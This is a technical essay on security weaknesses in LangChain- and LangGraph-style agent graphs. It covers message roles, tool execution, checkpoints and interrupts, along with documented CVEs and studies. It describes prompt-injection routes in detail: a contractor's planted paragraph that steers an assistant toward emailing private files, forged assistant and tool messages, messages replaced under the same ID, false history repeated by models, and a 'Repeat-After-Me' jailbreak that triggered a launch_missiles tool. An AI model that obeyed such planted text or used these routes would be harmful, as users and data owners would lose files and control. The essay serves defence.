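# Security of message flows and helper tools in LangChain-style agent graphs

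## How a graph passes messages and runs tools

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications around large language models. LangGraph, from the same company, arranges such an application as a graph of steps that share data, with rules for which step runs next. Developers use both to build agents, among other things. LangChain's *Agents* uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

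A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. A language model takes in text and outputs text, some of it in a fixed structure that names a tool and its arguments, but it never runs the tool itself. The orchestrator, which is ordinary code, calls the model, reads its output, runs the tools and selects the next step.

Agent graphs have a security problem because a model's output depends on everything in its input, which can include web pages, files and replies from other programs, often written by people neither the user nor the developer knows. Their text can change which function the model selects, and that function may have access to private files or a mail server. Limiting the harm requires finding the points between the input and the function's execution where code or a person can block the action.

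Consider an office assistant that a developer writes with the 1.x Python releases of both libraries. A project manager asks it to summarise a status report, a text file that several colleagues and an outside contractor have edited. The assistant holds five tools:

| Tool | Arguments | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | path | returns the text of a file |
| `summarise_document` | text | returns a shorter version of the text |
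| `encode_text` | text | rewrites the text in Base64, a notation that uses only letters, digits and a few signs |
| `write_report` | name, body | saves a document in a shared folder |
| `send_email` | recipient, subject, body | sends a message from the company's mail account |

Summarising the report takes `read_file` and `summarise_document`. The other three tools are there for other requests. Two of the five, `read_file` and `encode_text`, are helper tools, small functions that do a supporting job and that developers typically add quickly and don't revisit.

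### Messages and tool calls

Every step of the graph can read and update the graph state, shared data whose main entry is a list of messages. In LangChain, a message has a role, content and metadata such as an ID.

There are four types of message. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions. A user message (`HumanMessage`) holds the user's input, which can include text, images and files. An assistant message (`AIMessage`) holds what the model returned: text, tool calls, or both. A tool message (`ToolMessage`) holds the output of one tool call and that call's ID. It can also carry an artifact, which is extra data that the application can read but the model never receives.

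Models often keep nothing between calls, so the orchestrator resends the growing message list each time. A sentence that enters the list at the second step is therefore still part of the input at the tenth, and can still affect the output there, unless some code trims the list first.

The model receives a description of each tool alongside the messages. LangChain's *Tools* explains how to create a tool by writing a Python function and putting the marker `@tool` above it. By default, the function's name becomes the tool's name. Its docstring, the explanatory text at the top of the function, becomes the description. Its parameter types become the argument schema, which lists the arguments and the kind of value each one takes. For `read_file`, the model receives the name, perhaps a line about reading text files from the project folder, and the information that `path` is a string. The model doesn't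 receive the function's body, so if that code opens any file on the disk, the model's input doesn't show it.

The schema also omits some parameters. A tool can declare a parameter called `runtime`, which the orchestrator fills in when the tool runs. The function can use it to read the whole conversation, settings such as the user's ID, and long-term storage, so a tool may have many more inputs than its schema shows.

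When the model's output requests a tool, the orchestrator receives a tool call, which is a record with the tool's name, the arguments and a unique ID. (LangChain has a separate type for calls that do not parse.) The record does not include a reason for the call or a pointer to the message that led to it, so a call prompted by the user's words has the same form as one prompted by a line in a file.

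Some model providers run built-in tools, such as web search or a code interpreter, on their own servers. LangChain represents each use of these tools with distinct message blocks for the call and its result. These calls never reach the graph's own tool step, so a check that a developer places around that step does not cover them.

### The loop

LangChain's *Graph API* has three parts. State is the shared data. Nodes are functions that read the state, do some work and return an update. Edges determine which node comes next, and an edge can be fixed or conditional, in which case a routing function examines the state and returns the name of the next node. The wiring for the office assistant takes a few lines:

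```python
class State(TypedDict):
    messages: Annotated[list, add_messages]

graph = StateGraph(State)
graph.add_node("model", call_model)
graph.add_node("tools", ToolNode(five_tools))
graph.add_edge(START, "model")
graph.add_conditional_edges("model", tools_condition)
graph.add_edge("tools", "model")
app = graph.compile(checkpointer=InMemorySaver())
```

Here the developer writes the function `call_model`, which sends the list to the model and returns the reply. LangChain supplies the other named parts.

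The second line attaches a reducer to the message list. A node returns only its update, and the reducer is the function that merges this update into the existing value. Without a reducer, LangGraph overwrites the existing value, so a node that returned a single new message would erase the conversation. LangChain's *add_messages* appends new messages, but if a new message has the same ID as an existing one, it replaces it.

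After the model node runs, the routing function chooses the next step. LangChain's *tools_condition* sends the run to the tool node if the last assistant message contains tool calls, and otherwise ends the run. It checks only whether a call is present, not which tool the call names, what the arguments are, or whether the user wanted the call.

LangChain's *ToolNode* then executes the calls and returns a tool message for each ordinary tool. The fixed edge in the second-to-last line of wiring leads back to the model, and the cycle starts over. For the status report, a normal run looks like this:

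| Step | Node that ran | What the update adds to the message list | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (input) | user message: the request to summarise `status.txt` | model |
| 1 | model | assistant message: a call to `read_file` with path `status.txt`, ID `call_1` | tools |
| 2 | tools | tool message for `call_1`: the full text of the report | model |
| 3 | model | assistant message: a call to `summarise_document` with that text, ID `call_2` | tools |
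| 4 | tools | tool message for `call_2`: the summary | model |
| 5 | model | assistant message: the summary, no tool calls | end |

The list has one message after step 0 and six after step 5. The report's text enters at step 2 and is in the model's input at steps 3 and 5.

If the manager had asked about two reports, the assistant message at step 1 could have contained two calls to `read_file`. The tool node runs such calls in parallel and returns a separate tool message for each. LangChain requires every tool call in the history to have a tool message with the matching ID. Parallel execution matters a little for security because a harmless call and a harmful one can be in the same assistant message and start together. Both will have run before the model can respond to the result of either.

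When a tool call fails because of bad arguments, LangChain by default returns a tool message describing the problem so that the model can correct the call. It re-raises errors from inside the tool itself, such as a lost connection, and these stop the run unless other code handles them. Developers often prefer the agent to carry on, and LangChain's example of a custom handler catches every exception and puts its text into a tool message. As a result, error text from a remote server can end up in the model's input.

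Besides text, a tool can return a `Command` object, which can write to any part of the state and select the next node. Routing in a graph with such tools therefore depends partly on the tools' code. The `return_direct` option ends the loop and returns a tool's output to the caller without another model call. It applies only if every tool in the batch has it set; otherwise, all the results go back to the model.

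Most developers don't need to build this loop by hand, because LangChain's *create_agent* builds it from a model, a list of tools and an optional system prompt, which it puts at the front of the message list at each model call. It repeats the loop until a reply contains no tool calls, then returns the full list of messages. It also accepts middleware, which are functions that the orchestrator runs around model and tool calls and that can change or block them. Without middleware or interrupts, this agent has the same gap as the hand-built graph, because it runs a listed tool whenever it receives a well-formed call to it.

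LangGraph limits the length of the loop by counting super-steps. In each super-step, all the nodes due at that moment run. From version 1.1.4 the default limit is 10,007 super-steps, and LangChain gives 10,000 for versions 1.0.6 to 1.1.3. Each round of model and tools takes two super-steps, so a graph like the one above could go through about 5,000 rounds before an error stopped it. The limit prevents an endless loop but does little to prevent misuse, since sending an email takes only one round.

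### Saving and pausing a run

The graph so far loses its state when a run ends. To continue a conversation in a later run, it needs a checkpointer, the object in the last line of the wiring. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, this object saves a copy of the graph state, called a checkpoint, at the end of each super-step. The checkpoints of one conversation form a thread, which the application looks up by a `thread_id`. By LangChain's count, a graph with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one at the start, one with the user's input, and one after each node. By the same count, the run in the table above produces seven.

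Each checkpoint records the state's values, the nodes due to run next, a step number, and whether the checkpoint came from input, the loop or a manual update. After an incident, a developer can step through this history to find the message that came just before an unexpected tool call. The history can be incomplete, depending on the settings. `InMemorySaver` loses everything when the program restarts, and in the `exit` durability mode LangGraph saves only when the run stops, so the steps in between are missing.

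A caller can also change the history with the method `update_state`, which writes a new checkpoint on top of the old ones. LangGraph treats the change like an update from a node, and the caller can specify which one. That choice affects which node runs next. A run can also be replayed from an earlier checkpoint, and the later nodes then execute again, with real model calls and tool runs. If `send_email` ran after that checkpoint, a replay can send a second email.

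LangChain's documentation for the JavaScript edition states that new input does not clear an existing thread and that the reducers merge it into what is already there. The Python `add_messages` works the same way. So the text of the contractor's status report is still in the list when the manager comes back on Thursday with a different question. Information that should outlast a single thread goes in the store, a separate facility that LangChain intends for things like user preferences and shared facts.

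Checkpoints also let a graph pause, for example to ask a person for approval before a tool acts. When a node or tool calls `interrupt()`, LangGraph saves the state, passes a value such as a question to the application, and waits, indefinitely if necessary. The application resumes the run by invoking the graph with the same thread ID and a `Command(resume=...)`. The value given to `resume` becomes the result of the `interrupt()` call.

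LangChain explains that when a graph resumes after an interrupt, the whole node runs again from its beginning rather than from the line where it stopped, so anything it did before the interrupt happens twice. For example, a node that sends an email and then pauses for confirmation will send another email after the confirmation. The interrupt pauses the graph by raising an exception, so a broad error handler around the call will catch the exception and prevent the pause.

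A seemingly older alternative is to use `interrupt_before` or `interrupt_after`, which pause the graph before or after a named node. In the reference entry for its ready-made agent, LangChain suggests `interrupt_before` for adding a user confirmation. In its guide to interrupts, however, it recommends using these static pauses only for debugging, not for human review.

### What depends on the model and what is fixed

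In the default loop, the model's output determines whether a tool runs, which tool it is, what arguments it receives, how many calls are made at once, and when the work is finished. For `send_email`, the arguments include the recipient and the full text of the body.

Fixed code determines the rest. The developer writes the tools and chooses which ones the agent has. The developer can also vary this list, and LangChain gives examples that filter it by the user's role or login status. The orchestrator builds the model's input, routes according to whether the model called a tool, runs the function, merges the result into the state, saves checkpoints and enforces the step limit.

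Neither half includes authorization unless somebody adds it. Authorization is a decision, by code or by a person, that this request may use this tool on this resource. The closest thing in the standard loop is the schema check, which only checks the form of the call. A `send_email` call with a stranger's address and the text of a payroll file is valid under that check. If the manager's task did not call for the email and no rule or person allowed it, running the call is an unauthorized invocation, even if the address turns out not to exist.

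### Where an attacker can write

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the text arrives in data the model reads, such as a document or a tool result.

Suppose the contractor adds a paragraph to the status report that tells the assistant to email another file. Steps 0 to 2 don't change, because the call to `read_file` is still legitimate and the file is the right one. At step 3 the model's input contains the manager's request and the contractor's paragraph, both as text in one list. If the model then calls `summarise_document`, the attack has failed. If it calls `read_file` with a different path, the orchestrator still works as designed. The router finds the tool call, the tool node runs it and adds a private file to the list, and the next call could be to `send_email`.

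The contractor's file is one of several places where hostile text or data can get in. For a graph of this kind there are six:

- The user's request. Here the attacker is the user, and the target is whoever runs the application or owns the data behind it. This matters most for an assistant that is open to the public and whose tools have more access than its users do.
- A retrieved document. The attacker needs only the ability to edit something the agent will read, and need not have an account with the application. The text usually enters as a tool message, though some applications fetch documents before the first model call and paste them into the user message or the system prompt.
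- A tool result. A reply from an outside service, a search listing or an error text goes into the list just as a file does. In LangChain 1.x a tool can return images and other media along with text, if the model supports them, so the hostile part need not be a string.
- A stored record. Text that got into a checkpoint comes back whenever the thread continues, and text in a store can come back in other threads. LangChain demonstrates the store with one tool that saves a name, an age and an email address and another that fetches them in a later session. The name is free text, so an instruction planted there on Monday could reach the model on Friday, in a conversation that the attacker never took part in.
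- Another agent's message. An agent from `create_agent` can serve as a node inside a larger graph, and its output then becomes input for the agents around it. An attacker who has influenced the first agent through a web page can reach the second one this way, even if the second has no web access.
- A request to the application's own interface. Behind the chat window there is usually a web address that accepts structured data and passes it to the graph. If the application forwards that data unchecked, a caller may be able to send a whole list of messages with roles of their choosing, somebody else's thread ID, or the value that resumes a paused run. `add_messages` helps here without meaning to, because it converts plain dictionaries into message objects. An attacker in this position may not need prompt injection at all: a forged approval can release a waiting tool without a word of persuasion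 to the model.

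## What a message's role shows about its origin

In the message list from the office assistant's run, the manager's request has the role user, the requests for tools have the role assistant, and the text of the status report has the role tool. A role only describes the part a message plays in the conversation, and the code that adds the message chooses it, so the role doesn't reliably show who wrote the content. A message's origin is the person, program or document that its content came from, and the graph can run without a record of it.

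Authority, which is what the person or program behind a request is entitled to have done, is separate from both. The contractor is allowed to edit the status report, and the manager is allowed to have it summarised. If neither is allowed to send the payroll file to an outside address, a message's role label does not give them that permission.

Microsoft's security guidance for Agent Framework, its library for building agents, assigns a trust level to each message role. System messages get the highest level. User, assistant and tool messages are all considered untrusted, including assistant messages because the model that generates them is an external system. The trust level for system messages depends on developers following a rule that they must never put untrusted input there. A developer who pastes a fetched web page into the system prompt breaks that rule, but the message is still labeled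 as a system message.

A flaw in Pydantic AI, another Python framework for agents, gave file references from a client the server's access rights. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3693* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, a client that could submit message history could include references to arbitrary files in the application's cloud storage or model-provider account. The server forwarded these references, and the model provider fetched the files with the server's credentials.

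### A document quoted in a tool message

In the office assistant's run, step 2 adds a tool message with the full text of `status.txt`. The message's role is accurate, and its call ID matches the earlier call to `read_file`, so a developer can tell which function returned the text and which path it opened.

When `read_file` returns a file that several people have edited, the tool message holds all their work as one string, with nothing to separate a contractor's paragraph from the rest. The message's role identifies only the last step by which the text reached the message list. The same role also covers very different degrees of outside control. `encode_text` and `read_file` both produce tool messages, but the output of `encode_text` follows entirely from its input and a few lines of the developer's code, whereas anyone with edit access to the file can determine the output of `read_file`.

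The usefulness of an accurate label depends partly on whether models reliably give tool messages less weight than user messages. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer the source of a text from how it sounds rather than from its label. They built probes, which are measurements on a model's internal state, to estimate which role the model attributes to a text, and found that injected text occupied the same region of that internal space as the role it imitated. In their test attack, they placed invented reasoning in user prompts and tool outputs, and the models mistook it for their own. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, with baselines near zero, and the degree of confusion predicted success before the model generated any tokens.

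If this is right, a command in the contractor's paragraph can work just because it reads as if a manager wrote it. Ordinary code has the opposite weakness, since it checks the label but not the style.

### A summary that becomes an assistant message

Long threads cost money and eventually exceed the model's input limit, so a developer might add a node that condenses old material. A short version could look like this:

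```python
def condense(state):
    report = state["messages"][-1]     # tool message: the status report
    summary = model.invoke("Summarise: " + report.content)
    return {"messages": [("assistant", summary.content)]}
```

The last line gives the summary the role assistant. That's defensible because a model wrote the sentences, but the facts came from the file, and the new message doesn't mention the file or its editors. If the contractor wrote that finance had approved a new bank account for payments, the list now contains an assistant message saying so, which looks much like the assistant's own conclusion.

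The role `assistant` doesn't show that a model was involved. LangChain's reference entry for `add_messages` includes a graph with no model, in which a one-line node returns the fixed text "Hello" with that role. The reducer turns it into an ordinary `AIMessage`.

While the original tool message remains in the list, a careful reader can compare it with the condensed version, but the purpose of condensing is usually to remove the original. Every tool call needs a matching tool message, so a developer who deletes the tool message containing the report must also deal with the assistant message that requested it, and the simplest way is to delete both. After that, nothing in the current list shows that the assistant opened a file. Earlier checkpoints may still hold the deleted messages, so an investigator could find them later, but the model's next input comes from the current list.

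Comparing text won't reliably link the assistant message back to the file either. A summary paraphrases, so a program that searches the message for sentences from the file may find none.

This account of the summary node is an inference from the way messages work. The closest experiment is in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They use "trust propagation" to refer to whether provenance and the original authority remain distinguishable as data and requests pass between components. In one setup, an attacker hides an instruction in a legitimate project summary. An upstream agent extracts it into a structured handoff with an action, a target file, a justification and a claim of administrative authority. The first agent received the instruction as text in a document, but the next agent receives it as something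 like a work order.

Preserving a message's origin through such steps requires an additional mechanism, such as the trusted and untrusted labels that stay attached to content in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### A message replaced under the same ID

A summary node usually leaves a new message as evidence. An update that reuses a message ID leaves less evidence, because the reducer replaces the old message with the new one in the same position.

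In LangChain's example, a user message changes from "Hello" to "Hello again". The feature has ordinary uses, such as letting a node correct or shorten an earlier message without leaving two versions in the list.

Suppose an update has the same ID as the manager's request and the role user, and its text asks the assistant to email the payroll file. After the merge, the list has the same number of messages, but the manager now appears to have asked for the email. A program that checks each tool call against the user's request would use the replacement and could let the call through. The documentation gives a matching ID as the condition for a replacement and doesn't mention role or author, so an update could presumably also turn an assistant message into a user message.

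The contractor can't do this by writing in the status report. Text inside a tool result stays inside that tool message and doesn't acquire an ID of its own. Overwriting needs something that can write to the state:

- a node in the graph;
- a tool that returns a `Command`;
- code that calls `update_state`;
- a client, if the application forwards its messages with their IDs intact.

It also needs the right ID. The reducer assigns an ID to any message that arrives without one, so an outsider can't guess IDs just by counting upwards. But an application that returns complete messages to the browser probably discloses their IDs too.

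In *INVALID_CHAT_HISTORY*, its guide to an error about malformed message lists, LangChain explains how to repair a run that paused before its tools ran. The developer fetches the latest messages with `get_state`, removes unanswered tool calls or adds the missing tool messages, writes the result back with `update_state` and resumes the graph with `invoke(None, config)`.

The same procedure would probably also allow a change to the waiting call itself. Suppose a person reviews and approves a pending email to the manager. Before the graph resumes, another program writes an assistant message with the same ID but a different recipient. The tool node would then run the call currently in the state, sending an email to a recipient the person didn't approve. Binding the approval to the exact arguments and comparing them again immediately before execution would prevent this.

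Nobody appears to have reported such an attack on LangGraph. The possibility is an inference from documented behaviour, and the attack requires write access that a well-built application would withhold. If the run saved a checkpoint before the change, that checkpoint should still contain the original message. The current message list alone does not show that an earlier version existed.

### An assistant message supplied by the client

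An attacker can exploit a message's role most directly by writing an assistant message that already contains a tool call. If the orchestrator runs that call, the attacker doesn't have to persuade a model to make it.

LangChain's reference for the 1.x Python release lists three forms of input for `ToolNode`: the graph state, a message list by itself, or a bare list of tool calls. Given a message list, the node runs the calls in the last assistant message. The bare list bypasses message parsing, and LangChain intends it for testing and for programs that invoke tools themselves. The node's documented parameters cover its tools, name, tags, error handling, the location of the messages and optional wrappers around each call, but none sets who must have produced the call.

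An example in LangChain's reference for the JavaScript edition constructs an `AIMessage` by hand, with empty content and one call to a weather tool, and passes it to `ToolNode`. The node runs the tool and returns the result without involving a model. LangChain's package file for version 1.4.1 of that edition also describes the node as running the tools requested in the last `AIMessage`.

This design is reasonable for a component that developers need to test. A forged call still has to name one of the node's own tools and provide arguments that fit the schema. But the surrounding graph has to ensure that a model produced the call, and the usual loop does this only by the order of its steps. The model node runs immediately before the tool node, so the last assistant message is normally the one the model just returned.

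Suppose a version of the office assistant accepts a whole message list from the browser, and a client posts a list ending with an assistant message that calls `send_email`. According to LangChain, invoking an agent passes the supplied message to its state as an update, so the forged message would enter the list with the role the client gave it. The graph then starts at the model node, not at the tools.

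The standard agent, built with `create_agent`, should reject the forged message. LangChain states that the model node raises an error when an assistant message has tool calls with no corresponding tool messages. The first cause it lists is a developer passing such a message list to `graph.invoke`, which shows that the graph's input can include an assistant message with tool calls.

However, the check doesn't cover origin. A client could add a forged tool message with the matching ID, and the list would be well formed. The model's input would then describe a tool run that never happened, such as a lookup that returned "payment approved", and the model could well act on that result in its next call.

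LangChain's developers considered invented tool messages. Supermodel Tools, a site that documents open-source code, has a copy of the `create_agent` source from February 2026, which includes the function that routes the run after the model node. If an assistant message has tool calls but none is still pending, the function sends the run back to the model node. According to a code comment, this situation "suggests the injection of artificial tool messages".

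To get LangGraph to execute a forged call, an attacker would therefore need a graph or an interface that departs from the standard loop. For example, an application might keep the conversation in the browser and let the client return an approved assistant message straight to the tool node. Another might expose `update_state`, in which case the caller could submit a forged tool call as the model node's output, and the routing function would find it in the last assistant message. A developer could also pass client data to `ToolNode` as a bare list of calls.

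These routes are inferences from the documentation, as is the claim that a LangGraph server would treat client-supplied messages the same way as a local call to `invoke`. However, a server could filter roles before the input reaches the graph. A developer can quickly check this by posting an assistant message with a harmless tool call to a test deployment and inspecting the resulting state.

### Confirmed cases in other frameworks

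A direct route from message history to tool execution is documented for some other frameworks. *Trusted Message History*, a documentation page for Amazon Web Services' open-source agent framework Strands Agents, explains that an agent treats its history as trusted input. In the Python edition, if the most recent message contains a tool-call block, the agent runs that tool at its next invocation without calling the model first, so whoever wrote the block chooses both the tool and its arguments.

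Strands Agents recommends building the history only from data that the application produced. If an application must accept history from callers, it should remove tool-call blocks from the end of the list until the last message has none, since deleting one message can leave an earlier tool call at the end. This stops callers from triggering tools directly, but injected text and forged tool results elsewhere in the list still reach the model.

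Pydantic AI's filter for client-submitted history could be bypassed, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026). The adapters that connect Pydantic AI to web front ends removed unanswered tool calls from this history, but they chose which position in the list to inspect before they cleaned the messages. If the last message was empty after cleaning, the adapter dropped it, and the assistant message before it became the end of the list. The framework then ran that message's tool call without inspecting it. A client could trigger this by adding a system message at the end, because the adapters discarded clients' system messages by default.

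The flaw affected versions from 1.88.0 up to but not including 1.107.1, and from 2.0.0b1 up to but not including 2.5.0. It let a remote client run a registered server tool with arguments the client chose. Tools that required approval didn't run automatically by this route. Applications that placed their safety check around the model request were most at risk, because a forged call skips both the model and the check. OSV gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10.

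Langroid, another Python framework, had a simpler flaw. It represents a tool call as JSON text, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2579* (2026) describes how a user could make the framework run a tool by typing that text into the chat, without forging an assistant message. The flaw, also known as CVE-2026-54771, has a severity score of 8.1.

In Langroid, developers register a tool with two settings. `handle=True` connects the tool to the code that runs it, and `use=False` stops the framework from instructing the model to generate calls to it. `use=False` affected only the model's instructions. Langroid searched every incoming message for tool JSON and ran whatever matched a registered handler, without checking whether the message came from the user or the model. End users could therefore invoke a tool registered with `use=False`, although the advisory points out that a developer could reasonably take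 the setting to mean they couldn't.

The advisory's demonstration registers a tool with `use=False` that returns a secret marker, then sends matching JSON as a chat message and gets the marker back. Langroid already had a function that distinguished between senders, `has_tool_message_attempt`, which returned false for the user's message. But `get_tool_messages`, the function that led to execution, didn't check the recorded sender, so it parsed the same message and produced a tool call from it. OSV notes that in an application with file or database handlers, the consequences could include reading and writing files or running database queries.

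All versions before 0.65.3 were vulnerable. *CVE-2026-54771*, an account by the security firm SecureLayer7, describes the fix as a one-line change that indicates to the parsing function whether the recorded sender is the model. If the sender isn't the model, the function no longer converts JSON in the message into a call. Developers who upgrade don't have to change their configuration.

The fix works because Langroid's own code records the sender, and the chat user presumably can't edit that field. However, the new check looks only at the most recent source. If a user asked the model to repeat a piece of tool JSON, or if instructions in a document led it to do so, the recorded sender would be the model, and the check would probably let the call through. The fix establishes that a model produced the text, but the application has to determine elsewhere whether anyone with the right authority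 wanted the tool to run.

A message's role can be good evidence of its origin if only trusted code can assign it. Microsoft recommends this arrangement for AG-UI, a protocol that connects chat front ends to agents. The AG-UI specification gives assistant messages an optional field for tool calls, so a client that can write the whole message list can also write tool calls. Microsoft lists injected system, assistant and tool-call messages among the threats to a server that accepts AG-UI messages directly from browsers or mobile apps.

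Its remedy is an intermediate server that accepts only simple input, such as the user's text. The server constructs the message list, labels the text as a user message and decides which tools are available. The user's text is still untrusted, but the user can no longer choose the message's role. This should also work for LangGraph, because the server does its work before anything reaches the graph state. It doesn't help with the status report, whose text comes in later through a tool.

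### Measured effects of false history

Lazer and colleagues measured how often a model accepts false statements once they are in its history, which none of the cases so far does. They did this as part of a broader comparison of LangChain 1.2.17, LangGraph 1.1.10, AutoGen 0.7.5 and OpenClaw 2026.6.11, all running gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024.

The study consists of twelve experiments in five groups: prompt injection, unauthorized access to resources, unauthorized commands, memory poisoning, and attacks on trust between agents. The imagined attacker can submit instructions, influence retrieved content, supply files, manipulate memory inputs, or control or impersonate an untrusted agent. The attacker has no stolen credentials and no prior control of the computer. An attack counted as successful only if its specific unauthorized effect occurred, so a dangerous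 command that the model only proposed didn't count.

That standard is sensible, but the design limits what the results can establish. Lazer and colleagues used one model throughout, so they can't tell how a different model would have behaved, and they note that they can't attribute their prompt-injection results mainly to the model or to the frameworks. They also wrote some of the protective checks themselves, so when a protected configuration stopped an attack, the result applies to that configuration and the framework doesn't guarantee it. They didn't comprehensively test credential-based authentication or external policy engines, which many companies would use. Outside the two memory experiments, they report outcomes as verdicts such as "vulnerable" or "blocked", which don't show how often an attack would succeed over repeated attempts.

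The memory experiments, E9 and E10, report rates averaged over three runs with different random seeds. In E9, the researchers inserted fabricated claims about twelve operational subject areas into the conversation history. They presented the claims as a recap, a handoff, an emergency notice or a review after an incident, and then asked the agent questions. E10 used a separate long-term memory with 84 clean and 72 poisoned records, which the agents searched for material relevant to each of 228 questions. In both experiments, a program scored how similar in meaning the responses were to the false claims and counted a match when the score exceeded a fixed threshold, 0.62 in E9 and 0.70 in E10.

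| Framework | Workflow in E9 | E9: false claim repeated | E9: clean accuracy | E10: false claim repeated | E10: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | message list straight to the model | 78.0% | 87.5% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| LangGraph | draft, then verify | 92.6% | 90.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| AutoGen | responder, then critic | 92.8% | 90.3% | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenClaw | draft, then verify | 66.9% | 61.3% | 45.1% | 24.1% |

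In E9, the agents repeated the false claim in 66.9% to 92.8% of responses. No framework produced the claim in control sessions without the injected text, so the inserted history was the cause. The effect lasted over three consecutive questions, with LangGraph's rate staying between 91.7% and 95.8% and OpenClaw's between 60.4% and 64.6%.

Each framework ran a different workflow, so the figures in the table reflect the workflow as much as the framework and are not a security ranking. A developer could build LangChain's simple arrangement in LangGraph, or add a second model call in LangChain. The results suggest that a verification step alone gives little protection, since LangGraph and AutoGen both had a second stage and had the highest rates. This may be because a verifier that reads the same poisoned history has no independent fact to check the draft against, though the experiment didn't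 isolate this explanation.

OpenClaw has the lowest false-claim rate, but this looks less impressive given its clean accuracy of 61.3%. An agent that repeats less of its history will repeat fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones. A crude way to adjust for this is to divide the false-claim rate by clean accuracy, which gives OpenClaw the highest ratio, at about 1.09. LangGraph and AutoGen are just over 1.02, and LangChain is lowest at 0.89.

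The E10 results are even harder to rank. The four frameworks repeated stored false claims in 45.1% to 49.3% of responses. That spread of about four percentage points is smaller than the 6.9-point standard deviation of AutoGen's result across the three seeds. All four frameworks shared a search index, which retrieved a poisoned record 82.3% of the time. If every repeated claim came from a retrieved record, an agent that received a poisoned record repeated its claim in roughly 55% to 60% of cases.

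Clean accuracy in E10 was only 24.1% to 33.3%, which may be partly due to the scoring, because a correct answer in unexpected words can fall below the similarity threshold. Either way, an assistant that performed this badly on legitimate questions is a poor basis for estimating the risk in a working product. E9 is much stronger evidence that gpt-4o-mini repeats what it finds in its history, because clean accuracy there was near 90% for two of the frameworks.

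Neither experiment measured tool calls or required a forbidden action. The agents gave false answers, which is a failure of information integrity. E9 also varied how the false claims were framed, but the reported conditions don't compare the same claim under different roles. The high rates therefore don't show how much a tool label would have reduced the model's acceptance of the claim compared with a user or assistant label.

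## How text the model reads turns into a tool call

In E9 and E10, false history changed what the agents answered, but Lazer and colleagues didn't measure whether it changed which tools they ran. For an assistant that can send email, the second effect matters more. A tempting argument concludes that the orchestrator can trust a tool call anyway. Applied to a `send_email` call, it goes:

1. The call fits the tool's schema.
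2. The model produced the call.
3. The model follows the user.
4. So the user wants the email sent, and the orchestrator can send it.

### Where the argument breaks

Premise 1 holds for nearly every call that runs, including the calls attackers want. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts an attack as successful only if the model outputs the attacker's chosen tool name and argument names exactly, with the right numbers and nearly identical text arguments. Any call that meets this standard should also pass a schema check, so passing the check is no evidence against an attack.

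Premise 2 is false when a client forges an assistant message, as in the Strands Agents and Pydantic AI cases. Even when it's true, it doesn't establish why the model output the call. A model can output a call because the task needs it, because a document contained an instruction to make it, or because somebody told the model to copy out a string that happens to be a call.

Premise 3 describes a tendency that developers train into models, but that tendency doesn't guarantee a model's behavior on any single call. In the status report example, both the manager's request and the contractor's paragraph can affect the output. Even without an attacker, a model can pick the wrong tool by mistake, and the result is still an unauthorized invocation.

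Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that the call is permitted, because none of them establishes that the user has a right to what they asked for. If an employee asks the assistant for a colleague's payroll record, a model that follows the request perfectly may produce a well-formed call for data the employee isn't allowed to see.

### Text that makes a call look necessary

The better-known way for an attacker to get an unwanted tool call is to write part of the input so that the task appears to require the call. This can work because developers train models to call a tool when the input makes that tool look useful for the task.

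The crudest attempts tell the model to drop its task and do something else. A subtler attempt leaves the task alone and adds a step to it, for example by claiming that the status report's figures are incomplete without a second file. A call to `read_file` then looks like part of summarising. Kurakin and colleagues found something similar when they compared AI models as attackers. The most successful, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was better than the others at making the unwanted call look like a data dependency, meaning a step whose output the user's task needs. It was also better at wording the text so that it didn't look suspicious to the target model.

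Such a call need not break any safety rule. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. Reading a file or sending an email does not in itself violate these policies, so a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still make the call.

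### Text that the model only repeats

A model can also output a tool call even when it has no reason to think the task needs one. In *ToFu*, a paper mainly about testing tool code, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call Repeat-After-Me. The attacker has to know the format in which the system expects tool calls. They write a complete call in that format, with a tool and arguments of their choice, and ask the model to repeat it word for word. If the software around the model recognises the repeated text as a call, the orchestrator runs the tool.

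Ananto and colleagues demonstrate this in their Appendix B on LangGraph 1.2.0, with a graph that uses `ToolNode` and `tools_condition`, like the office assistant's. The model is llama3.1:8b, a small open model served locally with Ollama 0.6.2. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output. They gave the agent two dummy tools that only return a fixed list, one of them called `launch_missiles`. The only safeguard was a system prompt telling the model to decline dangerous requests.

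When the user first asked the model to repeat a `launch_missiles` call with a distance of 500, the model refused but printed the call at the end of its refusal. Nothing ran, because the call was only text. The user then described the request as hypothetical and asked for the quoted string alone. This time the reply contained no text, only a structured tool call with the distance 500, and `ToolNode` ran it immediately. After the tool returned its list, the model refused again, so someone who read only the final message would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked.

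Ananto and colleagues write that LangGraph parsed the call, but their log is at least as consistent with Ollama parsing the model's bare call text and LangGraph only executing the result. The log shows an empty text field with the call already in the field for tool calls, which suggests that Ollama converted the text before LangGraph received the message. LangGraph also didn't act on the call in the first reply, so unlike Langroid, it apparently doesn't search a reply's text for anything that resembles a call. This explanation is inferred from a single log.

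The call in the log seems to have arrived in the separate field that many model services use for tool calls, so having such a field probably doesn't prevent the attack. Whether the attack works depends on how the service decides what to put there. If the service converts any reply that consists entirely of well-formed call text, the model only has to repeat such text to make a call. But if the model has to mark a call with a special symbol that users and documents can't enter, repeating visible text should produce only text. The transcript doesn't test this difference, so applying a result for llama3.1:8b on Ollama to a hosted frontier model would require a new experiment.

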